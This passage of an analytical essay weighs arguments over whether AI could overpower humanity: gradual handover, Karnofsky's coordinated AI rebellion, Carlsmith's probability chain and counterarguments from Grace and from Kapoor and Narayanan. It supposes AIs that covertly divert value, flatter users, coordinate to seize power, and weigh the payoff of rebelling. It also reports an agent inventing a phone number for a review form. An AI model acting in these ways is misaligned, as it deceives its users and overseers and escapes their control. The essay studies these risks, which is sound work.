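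This disagreement is largely about whether formal ownership or authority brings real control. In Christiano's post, investors "own" shares in very profitable companies, but advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is having an effect. This is a possible counterexample, but it fits Davidson's analysis quite well because the advisers are misaligned. The British monarchy may be a better counterexample. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them, and no official has to deceive him. However, earlier monarchs lost their power to other people, and partly through violence, including the execution of Charles I. The case therefore shows that someone can keep formal authority after losing real control, but not that all humans could gradually lose control without violence.

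To test his own view, Davidson built the strongest version of the story he could. In this version, around twenty leading AI companies compete, along with hundreds of firms that adapt their models. The AIs do not seek power, but they pursue worthless aims of their own where they can get away with it. People use them anyway, because they would otherwise lose ground to rivals. Most people come to prefer AI that flatters them, so accurate warnings persuade only a minority. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AIs that divert more than 99% of the value towards the AIs' own aims. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He particularly doubts that AI would stay moderately misaligned for years while millions of AI researchers could be working on the problem.

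Handing decisions to AI may also not mean losing control. Davidson argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might serve them better than they serve themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* compares AI that accepts correction to prosthetic legs, which extend what their user can do, and other AI to a sedan chair, in which other people carry the user. All of this depends on people being able to tell whether an AI is serving them and to replace it if it isn't. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could do this, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for them to oversee closely.

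A further criticism, from the philosopher Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that accounts of gradual disempowerment contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which history gives little reason to expect. He borrows an image from Alex Roland, who has written on the history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička still thinks the prospect of very advanced AI could set off serious social conflict before the AI exists.

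Kulveit and colleagues argue that growing economic power would weaken the political and cultural means of resisting. Neither they nor Jedlička measures how strong resistance would be compared with competition. The timing of resistance probably matters a great deal. Davidson thinks that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, so it may be sensible to leave much of the work until later. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence comes from, people have the most influence while employers and governments still need their labour, and they would have less if they waited for clear evidence before responding.

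### What each route requires

Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs having lasting aims of their own, acting together, and being able to reach the physical world while people try to stop them (premises 4, 5 and 6 of the seven). It depends little on premise 7, that wealth becomes political and military power, because the AIs would acquire weapons and territory directly.

Unlike the route by numbers, gradual handover depends mainly on a version of premise 7, that economic dependence on AI shifts political control away from people. Sotala's gradual takeover does too. The AIs can work for rival companies and compete fiercely, since competition drives the process. Neither route strictly requires premises 1 to 3, about automated research and a growing lead, although faster progress would leave less time to respond.

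Evidence against one route may therefore not affect the other. If copies of the same AI could not cooperate, Karnofsky's argument would fail, but the handover argument would hardly change. Laws requiring judges, police and soldiers to be human would slow a handover but do much less to stop a large population of AIs that was already hostile and coordinated.

The handover argument also requires the loss of control to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence on AI or a temporary interruption of control is not enough, because people must also have lost any realistic means of restoring their influence. Even a permanent loss would not necessarily give any single actor a decisive strategic advantage, since many AI-run companies and states could hold each other in check.

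## The view that automating work does not lead to decisive power

People who hold this view mostly accept that AI will transform the economy, and some accept that it will keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they doubt that this capability will lead to power over everyone else. They expect institutions to adopt AI slowly and keep control of it, and they expect anyone who tried to seize power with AI to face opponents who also have AI.

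### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI with electricity and expect it to have profound effects. But they think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate, because different species and machines can't be placed on a single scale of intelligence. They think power matters instead, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools allow them to change the planet's climate. Kapoor and Narayanan count AI among these tools, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it.

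Kapoor and Narayanan divide the fear of losing control into two steps: more capable AI gains more power, and then powerful AI acts against people. Those who expect superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to give AI the right goals. Kapoor and Narayanan would intervene at the first step, by limiting the power of AI systems, however capable they become. They therefore dispute both the idea that much greater intelligence brings much greater power and premise 7, that economic resources become political and military power.

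Kapoor and Narayanan propose ordinary methods for controlling AI. A company can give an AI access only to the systems its task requires, as it already does with employees. Auditors can test the AI before and during use, circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a safety threshold, and designers can make its actions reversible. When part of a job needs superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for that part and leave people in charge of the whole. Kapoor and Narayanan don't recommend having a person approve every decision, because they expect that person to start approving decisions without checking them, or the company to lose out to a less careful rival.

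This last concession may extend to the other safeguards, because each puts whoever adopts it at some disadvantage and competition might remove it in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues predict something close to this in their account of gradual handover. The argument therefore needs safeguards that disadvantage their adopters very little, or laws that impose them on every competitor.

Kapoor and Narayanan also make two predictions that could count against their view if they turn out wrong. They expect that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits performance on both tasks and that people are already near the limit. The self-interest condition matters because some tests of AI persuasion only ask people to give a £20 bonus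 to charity, which many would do willingly.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that nothing in evolution would have made people the best possible forecasters. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that human ability depends on tools and training and so improves along with AI. But they acknowledge that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. Such a team plays as well as the program only while the program is trying to help. If people come to depend on AI advice in the same way in politics or war, their ability to perform as well as the AI will give them little protection, because it will depend on the AI trying to help them.

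### The pace of adoption

The newsletter describes many slow steps between a new capability and its effects on society. Developers have to turn a model into a product, users have to learn how to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using one on any given day. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

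AI as Normal Technology argues that an AI could not remove these obstacles by improving its own design, because they lie outside it. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore give little space to self-improvement, though they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes an earlier step, the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. The journalist Derek Thompson finds Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy convincing, and pointed out in 2026 that American growth was still about average and unemployment below 5%.

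But slow adoption only limits power that comes through adoption. A company or an army can use its own best system without waiting for hospitals and law firms to reorganise. Kokotajlo's argument that a takeover could come before any economic boom relies on this. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that AI's effects may well be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader can consistently accept one without the other. The evidence about adoption therefore supports their view of jobs much more than their view of power.

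### Position, tools and intelligence

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to discoveries that other people made and shared, and to banks, markets and instant communication. An AI could learn a great deal from the internet, but what it could do would also depend on whether people employed it, listened to it and let it own things.

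Grace thinks the usual argument confuses a person with a society when it treats one person's intelligence as the level an AI has to pass. In this view, a system twice as clever as anyone alive would not have technology twice as good, but could buy a somewhat larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

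She also doubts that intelligence outweighs money, allies and social standing. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only slightly cleverer than average. She answers the objection that people are too similar for such comparisons to tell us much by pointing to chess, where the best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while amateur play is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above random moves. So the human range is wide compared with what lies below it, at least in chess, though the comparison doesn't show how much lies above it.

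Much of this objection would not apply to a large enough population of AIs. Grace accepts that the total amount of AI labour matters. If all AI together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, it probably could not take over, but if it were as capable as a million human civilisations, it probably could. The hundreds of millions of copies Karnofsky describes would be on the scale of a society. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue more generally that existing work already answers her points or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. That seems right about individual intelligence but less clearly so about position, because a large population of AIs without property, votes or anyone's trust would still have to get hold of machines and money.

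Grace's other main point is that AI agents should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools. An AI agent that made art in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of 2022 with an image generator. If people can always get an agent's capabilities in the form of tools, agents may never be far ahead. Eric Drexler's proposal to provide advanced AI as a set of bounded services has a similar aim. Grace's point mainly concerns premise 4, because tools would let people get the work done without long-horizon agents. People also have reason to prefer tools if they can't tell what an agent's goals are.

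Grace thinks people with tools could conceivably be nearly as good as agents at large, important tasks. In her example scenario, tools do most advanced science, but agents have a substantial advantage in strategic situations that change quickly. That exception would be serious because wars and cyberattacks are such situations. She also guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating, and allows that AI systems might take power in the long run. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but that nobody has shown it to be overwhelmingly likely.

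### Many owners with comparable AI

Suppose one company controls 30% of the world's AI capacity and others control 70%, with systems about as good as the company's. The company's AI may be far more capable than any unaided person, but if the others unite against the company, they have more than twice its strength. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with trials coming out much as they do now. When a state or company is trying to dominate, this argument is an objection to premise 3, that a lead grows. When the AIs act for themselves, it is an objection to premise 5, that copies act together, because systems that work for rivals would all have to change sides.

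Cybersecurity offers a partial precedent. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that publicly available automatic tools have for years been better than people at finding certain software flaws. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan also believe that adversaries can match the most advanced AI within months. That would make it hard to keep dangerous capabilities from them, but also hard for anyone to stay far ahead. The AI Futures Project found a gap of at most two months between the leading American companies, which is consistent with this view, although a lead of a few months could matter much more if research speeds up sharply.

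Competition protects people better against domination than against damage. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. An attacker who only wants to do harm can choose the weakest of these targets, but dominating the world also requires defeating the strongest opponents.

A balance of power between owners of AI may also do little for people who own none. Ten governments, for example, could hold one another in check while none of them needed its own citizens. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about armies with no soldiers who could refuse an order applies here too. *Extreme power concentration*, another LessWrong post, argues that automation would shift power towards whoever controls the AI even if no country or company were far ahead.

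Grace compares AI with corporations. Large companies can do things no individual could, have goals that differ from most people's, and seek power, yet other organised groups mostly keep them under control. She argues that the usual case for AI catastrophe, with a few words changed, would imply that corporations will take over the world. She accepts that the relevant difference may be that companies are made of people, who restrain them from inside, but says the argument about AI then has to include it. If that is the difference, the comparison becomes less reassuring as companies replace their staff with AI.

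### What AIs could gain from property and trade

Another argument allows that AIs might be able to seize power and holds that they would usually do better within the law. An AI that could own property, make contracts and go to court could get much of what it wanted by trading. Rebellion would put all of that at risk and would destroy some of the wealth it was meant to capture. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett have both defended versions of this argument. (Barnett and Ege Erdil also expect most of AI's economic value to come from broad automation and relatively little from automated research.)

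A simple calculation helps to show when the argument works. Let *s* be the share of the world's wealth that AIs expect to hold under the law, *p* their chance of winning a rebellion, and *d* the fraction of wealth that the conflict would destroy. Suppose they would own everything left if they won and nothing if they lost. AIs that care only about their expected wealth then gain from rebelling if

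p × (1 − d) > s

If AIs expect to hold 10% of the wealth without a conflict, and a conflict would destroy half of all wealth, they need a better than 20% chance of winning to gain from fighting. If they own nothing, any chance is enough. AIs with modest aims would be more reluctant to fight. Grace makes a related point about her own goals. She would like some good romance, but taking over the universe is a hopelessly inefficient way to get it. How much easier a takeover would be for an AI is an empirical question.

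The inequality shows two problems with this argument. First, Grace thinks it quite plausible that AI systems won't be paid and that their owners will keep the proceeds of their work. In that case *s* is close to zero, and the argument gives more reason to let AIs own property than to expect peace. Second, *p* rises as AIs become stronger. If they were almost certain to win and would lose little by fighting, they would have a reason to rebel unless they already owned nearly everything, in which case people would already have lost most of their economic influence.

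Defenders can answer that AIs would need law to settle disputes among themselves, and that confiscating human property would make every AI worry that it could be next. This answer has some force, but many past legal systems protected the property of some people while treating others as property. The argument is mainly about whether AI would seize power and doesn't settle whether it could. It still bears on premise 5, because AIs with something to lose are less likely to join a rebellion that needs most of them to take part.

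### Concessions and responses in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan have made some significant concessions about capability. In April 2026 they and fifteen colleagues described an experiment in which an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and took it through Apple's review process. The agent forgot where it had stored some login details and made up a phone number for the review form, and a person had to step in once. The app is now available in the App Store. Building and submitting it cost about $25, but the whole experiment cost about $1,000 because the agent put so much effort into checking on the app's progress.

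In May they criticised Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help. They therefore accept that agents have much of the ability premise 4 requires, though only for goals that people have set.

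Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that an attacker, unlike a business, doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt, and that AI might give attackers a temporary advantage, as the early internet did. Thompson, who disagrees with them about risk, argues that AI is dangerous in ways even its developers can't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that limits on who can use advanced AI would gain a few months at most. They would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by helping hospitals find flaws in their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

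This requires governments to pass laws, provide money and coordinate many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the American record so far underwhelming. They write in AI as Normal Technology that their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction". Their confidence that people will keep control therefore depends partly on work that, by their own account, institutions have mostly not yet done.

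## Which premises the main texts argue for and which they assume

Grace objects that nobody has shown AI catastrophe to be overwhelmingly likely, and part of the objection is that arguments are missing. Writers who think AI could gain decisive power argue for some of the seven bridging premises, but they build others into their definitions or ask the reader to grant them.

### Five ways to treat a premise

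- **Defined.** The premise is part of what a term means. If "superintelligence" means a system that can outmanoeuvre everyone, nobody has to show that a superintelligence could do so, but it becomes harder to show that anyone will build one.
- **Supposed.** The writer asks the reader to grant the premise and works out what would follow.
- **Asserted.** The writer states the premise, perhaps with examples or a story, but gives little general reason to believe it.
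- **Argued.** The writer gives reasons for it.
- **Quantified.** The writer also estimates the size of the effect from data or a model.

The table applies this scale to eight texts, two of which are new here. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith sets out a six-step argument and gives each step a probability. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, covers malicious use, competitive races, failures inside organisations, and rogue AI. A dash means the text's main argument doesn't need the premise or barely addresses it. The grades are judgements, and another reader might move some by a step.

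| Text | 1. AI research | 2. Acceleration | 3. Growing lead | 4. Long-horizon agents | 5. Copies act together | 6. Physical reach | 7. Wealth becomes power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Defined | Argued | Argued | Supposed | – | Defined | Defined |
| Carlsmith | – | – | – | Argued | Asserted | Asserted | Partly defined |
| Karnofsky in Cold Takes | – | – | – | Supposed | Supposed | Asserted | Asserted |
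| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | – | – | – | Argued | – | Asserted | Argued |
| *AI 2027* | Quantified | Quantified | Quantified | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | – | – | – | – | – | Supposed | Argued |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Defined | Asserted | – | Argued | – | Asserted | Asserted |
| 80,000 Hours | Asserted | Argued | – | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted |

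The texts argue for acceleration in the most detail. Bostrom uses a ratio of design effort to difficulty, and *AI 2027* uses multipliers, although these rest largely on judgement. 80,000 Hours argues from the same feedback loop. As part of its evidence that AI can do the research, it cites a finding that AI systems outperform people at research tasks when both have only two hours. Carlsmith doesn't rely on the first three premises. He thinks serious risks could arise without a fast takeoff, an intelligence explosion or one actor pulling ahead, and he notes that anyone who expects feedback loops to produce explosive growth instead of fading has to justify that expectation.

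The texts differ a good deal in how they treat the premise about long-horizon agents. Two well-known theses about AI motives are that almost any goal can be combined with high intelligence and that most goals give a reason to seek resources. Bales and colleagues note that both theses assume AI systems will have goals of some kind, and they suggest that this assumption may deserve more scrutiny. Bostrom defended both theses, and his main argument starts from an AI that already has a final goal, though a later chapter considers software without one.

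Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect planning agents. Many tasks seem to need them, the most efficient way of developing a capable system may happen to produce one, and planning may emerge as a by-product as systems become more sophisticated. He also lists reasons for doubt, such as the advantages of specialised systems, which may need less planning.

Soares's institute, MIRI, makes a shorter argument in *The problem* (2025), an introduction to its case that AI threatens extinction. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". This claim is close to a definition. If it is right, anyone who expects AI to complete year-long projects must also expect it to behave as if it had goals. But a system could pursue a goal throughout a project and have no goals once the project ended, so the claim doesn't establish that AI would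 have lasting goals of its own.

The argument from numbers needs both premise 5, that copies act together, and premise 6, that digital skill reaches the physical world. The eight texts give thin support for either, with examples at most, except where a definition or supposition already includes the premise. 80,000 Hours writes that AIs "may be able to coordinate far more efficiently" than people do. Carlsmith says much the same in a list of possible advantages. Karnofsky describes several ways for AIs to obtain property and weapons, but only as examples of how this might work.

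### Power in the definition

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and are strategically aware. A strategically aware system understands, about as well as people do, what would happen if, for example, it got more computing power or kept people from turning it off. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that, when done at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. A system that kept accounts, answered customers and drove lorries could do most paid work without having advanced capabilities in this sense.

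Part of the link between economic ability and power is therefore built into the definition. A reader who doubts that AI able to do most jobs would have such skills should disagree with Carlsmith's first step, that it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070. He gives this step 65% and says he won't spend much time on it. The forecasts he cites are mostly about broad human-level ability or the economic claim. Cotra's model put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 above 65%, and a survey asked experts when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that met the survey's standard would also be better than people at strategy and hacking, so the forecast is relevant. AI that does only most paid work might come earlier, and Carlsmith doesn't separately estimate the gap between the two.

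His definition doesn't by itself establish that AI could overpower humanity. He deliberately set a low threshold, so some systems that meet it might not be very threatening, even collectively. Outperforming the best individual is easier than outperforming the best organisations, which will have the latest technology and AI systems of their own. He also accepts that the skills that bring power may change as society and technology change. For example, hacking skill is worth less against defences that AI has strengthened.

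One popular argument that intelligence brings power is that the fate of chimpanzees depends on people because people are more intelligent. Carlsmith calls this argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees.

Bostrom relies more heavily on definition. Sotala remarks that superintelligence interests people because, "by assumption", it has the mental abilities needed to take over the world. He would rather ask about an AI that has only those abilities, which he calls crucial capabilities. His examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. This approach avoids having to show that AI will surpass people at everything, but it requires working out how good an AI would need to be at each of these, which depends on how good the defences are at the time.

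### Karnofsky's open supposition

Karnofsky, by contrast, opens his Cold Takes essay by supposing that people keep building AI systems that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", so he assumes premise 5 and much of premise 4. His calculation of how many copies could run is the most quantitative part of the essay, but it doesn't directly support any of the seven premises and only shows how much the supposition would matter if it were true.

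The supposition matters most in his replies to objections about switching off the servers, about a balance of power between many owners, and about people seeing warning signs and acting in time. To the last, he replies that rebels can go from peace to war quickly once they see a chance to coordinate. All three replies would be much weaker if the AIs distrusted one another.

The essay therefore shows, at most, that if enough human-level AIs acted together against people, they could win. Karnofsky is clear about this condition, and Bales and colleagues keep it when they summarise his argument. An openly stated assumption is easier to deal with than a definition, because the reader can see exactly what is missing and look for it elsewhere. But readers may be misled if someone quotes the conclusion without the condition.

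### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith gives each step a probability conditional on all the earlier steps being true. The last column below shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
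| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounds the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but did not change the figures for the steps.

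Steps 3 and 4 are mostly about whether AI would seek power, and step 6 is about how bad the outcome would be. Most of the remaining argument from AI that does most paid work to AI that could overpower humanity is in step 5, which lowers the running product from 13.5% to 5.4%. The final answer would be about 13% if step 5 were certain and about 1.3% if its probability were 10%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also lists disempowerment separately from power-seeking. This is sensible because evidence that AI systems try to gain power is not evidence that they would succeed.

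Steps 4 and 5 are very far apart. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at $16 trillion. Carlsmith acknowledges that getting power is much harder than seeking it. He lists eleven factors that could matter, including secrecy, money, human labour and automated factories, and mentions obstacles to many of them. For instance, a factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars, and a large laboratory is hard to hide.

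Carlsmith also expects people to respond to serious incidents with recalls, new laws or even bans. Accidents did a lot to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and climate change is still getting worse. He goes as high as 40% because he thinks a world where AI systems have already done that much damage would be in a dire position, although it might still get the problem under control.

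That 40% is a single judgement that covers physical reach, coordination and the conversion of wealth into power. It also depends on how hard the AIs try and how well people respond, so it isn't an estimate of whether APS systems *could* overpower humanity if someone directed them to. The chance that they could must be at least as high under the same conditions, since they can't succeed at something beyond their abilities. But success in Carlsmith's sense need not give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because it could involve many AI systems that compete with one another and exclude people.

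### When premises stand or fall together

Multiplying the premises' probabilities is correct when each one is conditional on the earlier premises. Multiplying probabilities that were judged separately is a mistake, because the premises may share causes. For example, if AI turns out to be very good at long, untidy projects, it is more likely to be able to do frontier research, act as a long-horizon agent and organise a factory.

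Suppose that AI progress turns out to be either easy or hard, with equal probability. If it is easy, each of the seven premises has a 95% chance of being true, and if it is hard, each has a 65% chance. Someone who considered any premise alone would give it 80%. Multiplying seven of these gives 0.8⁷, or 21%. The correct figure is the average of the two cases:

½ × 0.95⁷ + ½ × 0.65⁷ ≈ 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37

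Ignoring the shared cause makes the conclusion look not much more than half as likely as it is.

Carlsmith warns that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, so they may make this mistake even when they intend their figures to be conditional. People are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument looks weaker the more premises its author divides it into. Twenty premises at 95% each give a combined probability of only 36%. Yudkowsky calls errors of this kind the "multiple stage fallacy". The opposite mistake is also possible, because an argument with only one or two steps can hide how many things must be true for its conclusion to hold.

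To check his estimate, Carlsmith rewrote the argument in three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. He doubts that this removes much bias, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps. Low and high values for the six steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The product is a fair summary of what he believed in 2021, but it isn't precise to two digits.

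### Several routes to the same result

A chain of premises gives the probability of only one route to AI overpowering humanity. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, replied to critics who describe the case for AI risk as a series of events that must all happen. He set out four ways in which AIs could gain a decisive advantage, and blocking one would leave the others open. Software for general intelligence might arrive when there is already plenty of hardware to run it on. AIs might design faster and faster computers for themselves. They might design more and more intelligent successors. Power might also pass to them gradually as they take over more work.

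Carlsmith accepts the general point. His figure leaves out catastrophes that could happen even if one of his steps is false, for example if someone builds an APS system out of scientific curiosity when there is no strong incentive to. He would add a percentage point or two for these. He also leaves out cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, so his total does not cover every way AI could produce a decisive advantage.

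How much the extra routes add to the overall probability depends on which premises they share. Suppose again that each premise has a probability of 80%, independently of the others. A route that needs all seven then succeeds 21% of the time, and one that needs only premises 4, 5 and 6 succeeds 51% of the time. The chance that at least one of these routes succeeds is still 51%, because the longer route works only when the shorter one does. Adding the two probabilities would give 72%, and treating the routes as independent would give 61%, but both figures are too high because they ignore this overlap.

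Routes that share few premises add much more to the total probability. Karnofsky's argument from numbers requires AIs to cooperate, while the gradual handover can proceed even if they compete. If these routes were independent and had chances of 20% and 10%, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 28%. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly finds that risks from misuse or accidents rest on different assumptions about what AI can do than risks from AI that pursues its own goals.

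Sotala's four routes fall somewhere in between. He says they can combine and reinforce one another, as when plentiful hardware helps AIs design faster computers, which makes them more dangerous. But they may also fail together, because the first three all depend on somebody creating a very capable general system.

Listing more routes also tends to raise the probability of catastrophe more than the probability of world domination. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala (2019) thinks it may be unwise to focus only on a decisive advantage, since an AI with a lesser one could still do enormous harm. Only two of the four example scenarios in his summary of that work end in a decisive advantage. In one of the others, many weak AIs attack early to avoid being preempted by rivals, and people contain them after catastrophic damage. This scenario does not make the strategic claim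 more probable.

The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* cites Carlsmith for the chain of premises that must all hold, and Soares for the view that there are many routes to disaster. It describes both as simplifications, and suggests that a disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. The seven premises fit this mixed form better than either simple model. Nobody has estimated all the routes in it and how far they overlap, so the arithmetic alone doesn't give much support to either a very low or a very high overall figure. MIRI reports that its research leaders would put the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively soon. The gap between that figure and Carlsmith's 5% is far too large to explain by how he multiplied probabilities.

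### Assumed is not the same as false

Whether a writer argues for a premise or assumes it is weak evidence of whether the premise is true. A premise that Karnofsky assumes may have good support in someone else's work, and a writer may argue for a premise at length, with numbers, and still be wrong.

One text's argument can support another's premise only if both writers mean the same thing. Karnofsky's argument requires AIs that behave well, possibly for years, while they wait for a chance to act together. Carlsmith's argument for planning agents does not supply that premise, because his standard for planning is much lower. It includes AlphaGo, a program that plans its moves in the board game Go. He says a planning system need not have long-term objectives, or any objective that lasts beyond the task it has been given. His 80% probability of incentives to build APS systems therefore can't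 be used as the probability of incentives to build AIs that would wait and coordinate as Karnofsky describes.

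## Whether automating most paid work includes automating frontier AI research

The first bridging premise is true by definition for Bostrom, and for Yudkowsky and Soares, because a system that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at AI research. But AI could do most paid work without doing any AI research, because very few people work on frontier systems. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 of the world's 3.5 billion workers do. They would make up about 0.0003% of the workforce, and if each earned a million dollars a year, their pay would total about 0.01% of world output. Even if both shares were a hundred times larger, AI could do most paid work while people still did all the frontier research.

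So the premise needs support from what frontier research involves. Someone trying to improve a frontier model has to write and debug code, run experiments, interpret the results, and decide which ideas deserve more computing power. Premise 1 fails only if AI learns to do all of this after it can do most other jobs. People would then still be designing AI's successors while AI did most paid work. Six months of this might hardly matter, but twenty years would give rivals time to catch up and governments time to adapt.

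### Why research might come first, last or at the same time

The main reason to expect AI research to be automated before most other paid work is that much of it is easy to check. Developers train AI partly by trial and error, which works best when a computer can score each attempt quickly and cheaply. A test can often show within hours whether a change to some training code makes a small model learn faster, whereas it may take years to find out whether a manager's decision was right. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several research tasks with a fixed scoring measure on which AI agents have already beaten experts. In one, the agents made a small language model train faster, and in another they used weaker models to train stronger ones.

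People who expect research to be automated last emphasise the parts that no quick test can score. A researcher has to choose a question worth answering, recognise when an approach has failed, and keep a project coherent for months. If these tasks are the hardest to automate, AI will take over bookkeeping and customer service before research.

But many other jobs also require judgement and persistence. A system that could run a messy project for months would be useful to almost any employer, so a single advance in reliability might make it possible to automate AI research and many other occupations at the same time.

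### Erdil and Barnett's argument

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that by the time AI can do everything a researcher does, it will already have taken over a large share of ordinary work. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The rest require things like laboratory skill, coordination with other people, and keeping track of a long project. When they asked an AI model, GPT-4.5, to classify the tasks in twelve research occupations, the results were similar.

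They think profit incentives support the same conclusion, because AI companies should earn more by automating ordinary office tasks than by building systems for scientists. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research and development, and a company that does research captures only part of the benefit.

Erdil and Barnett's central claim is that AI able to replace researchers could replace most other workers. Premise 1 requires the converse, that AI able to replace most workers could replace AI researchers. If Erdil and Barnett are right that AI will be able to do most other work before it can do research, premise 1 will be false for a while, though probably not permanently, since they expect AI to eventually outperform people at nearly all economically valuable activities.

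Critics reply that AI research has features that make it easier to automate than many other jobs. Unlike medical research, it involves no tissue samples or toxic materials. Failed experiments often do little harm, and one very good idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. Few regulations require a human to do the work. AI companies understand this job better than any other and have detailed records of how their staff do it.

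Pay also matters, because if the first capable systems are expensive to run, companies will use them where they would otherwise pay very high salaries. This already seems to be happening at OpenAI, whose researchers use more AI than most employers would buy to help someone answer customers' emails. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its researchers use AI, the median user in August consumed more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and a user at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000.

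These replies seriously weaken the argument from profit, because a company can use its best system for its own research even if the rest of the economy offers a larger market. They do less to answer the argument from ability. High salaries and light regulation give companies a reason to automate research early but don't make research easier to automate, and Erdil and Barnett's point about long, coherent projects applies to AI research as much as to medicine.

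### Narrow and broad capabilities

The disagreement is partly about whether "AI capability" is one thing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capability, the ability to improve the algorithms used to build AI, from broad capability, the ability to do things that raise economic output. In its model, only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so research could speed up while output in the rest of the economy does not.

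They suggest this could happen, for example, if larger training runs are enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms while a shortage of data holds it back in other practical fields. An AI can produce its own data on algorithms by running experiments, but it has no equally quick way to learn what goes wrong on a building site.

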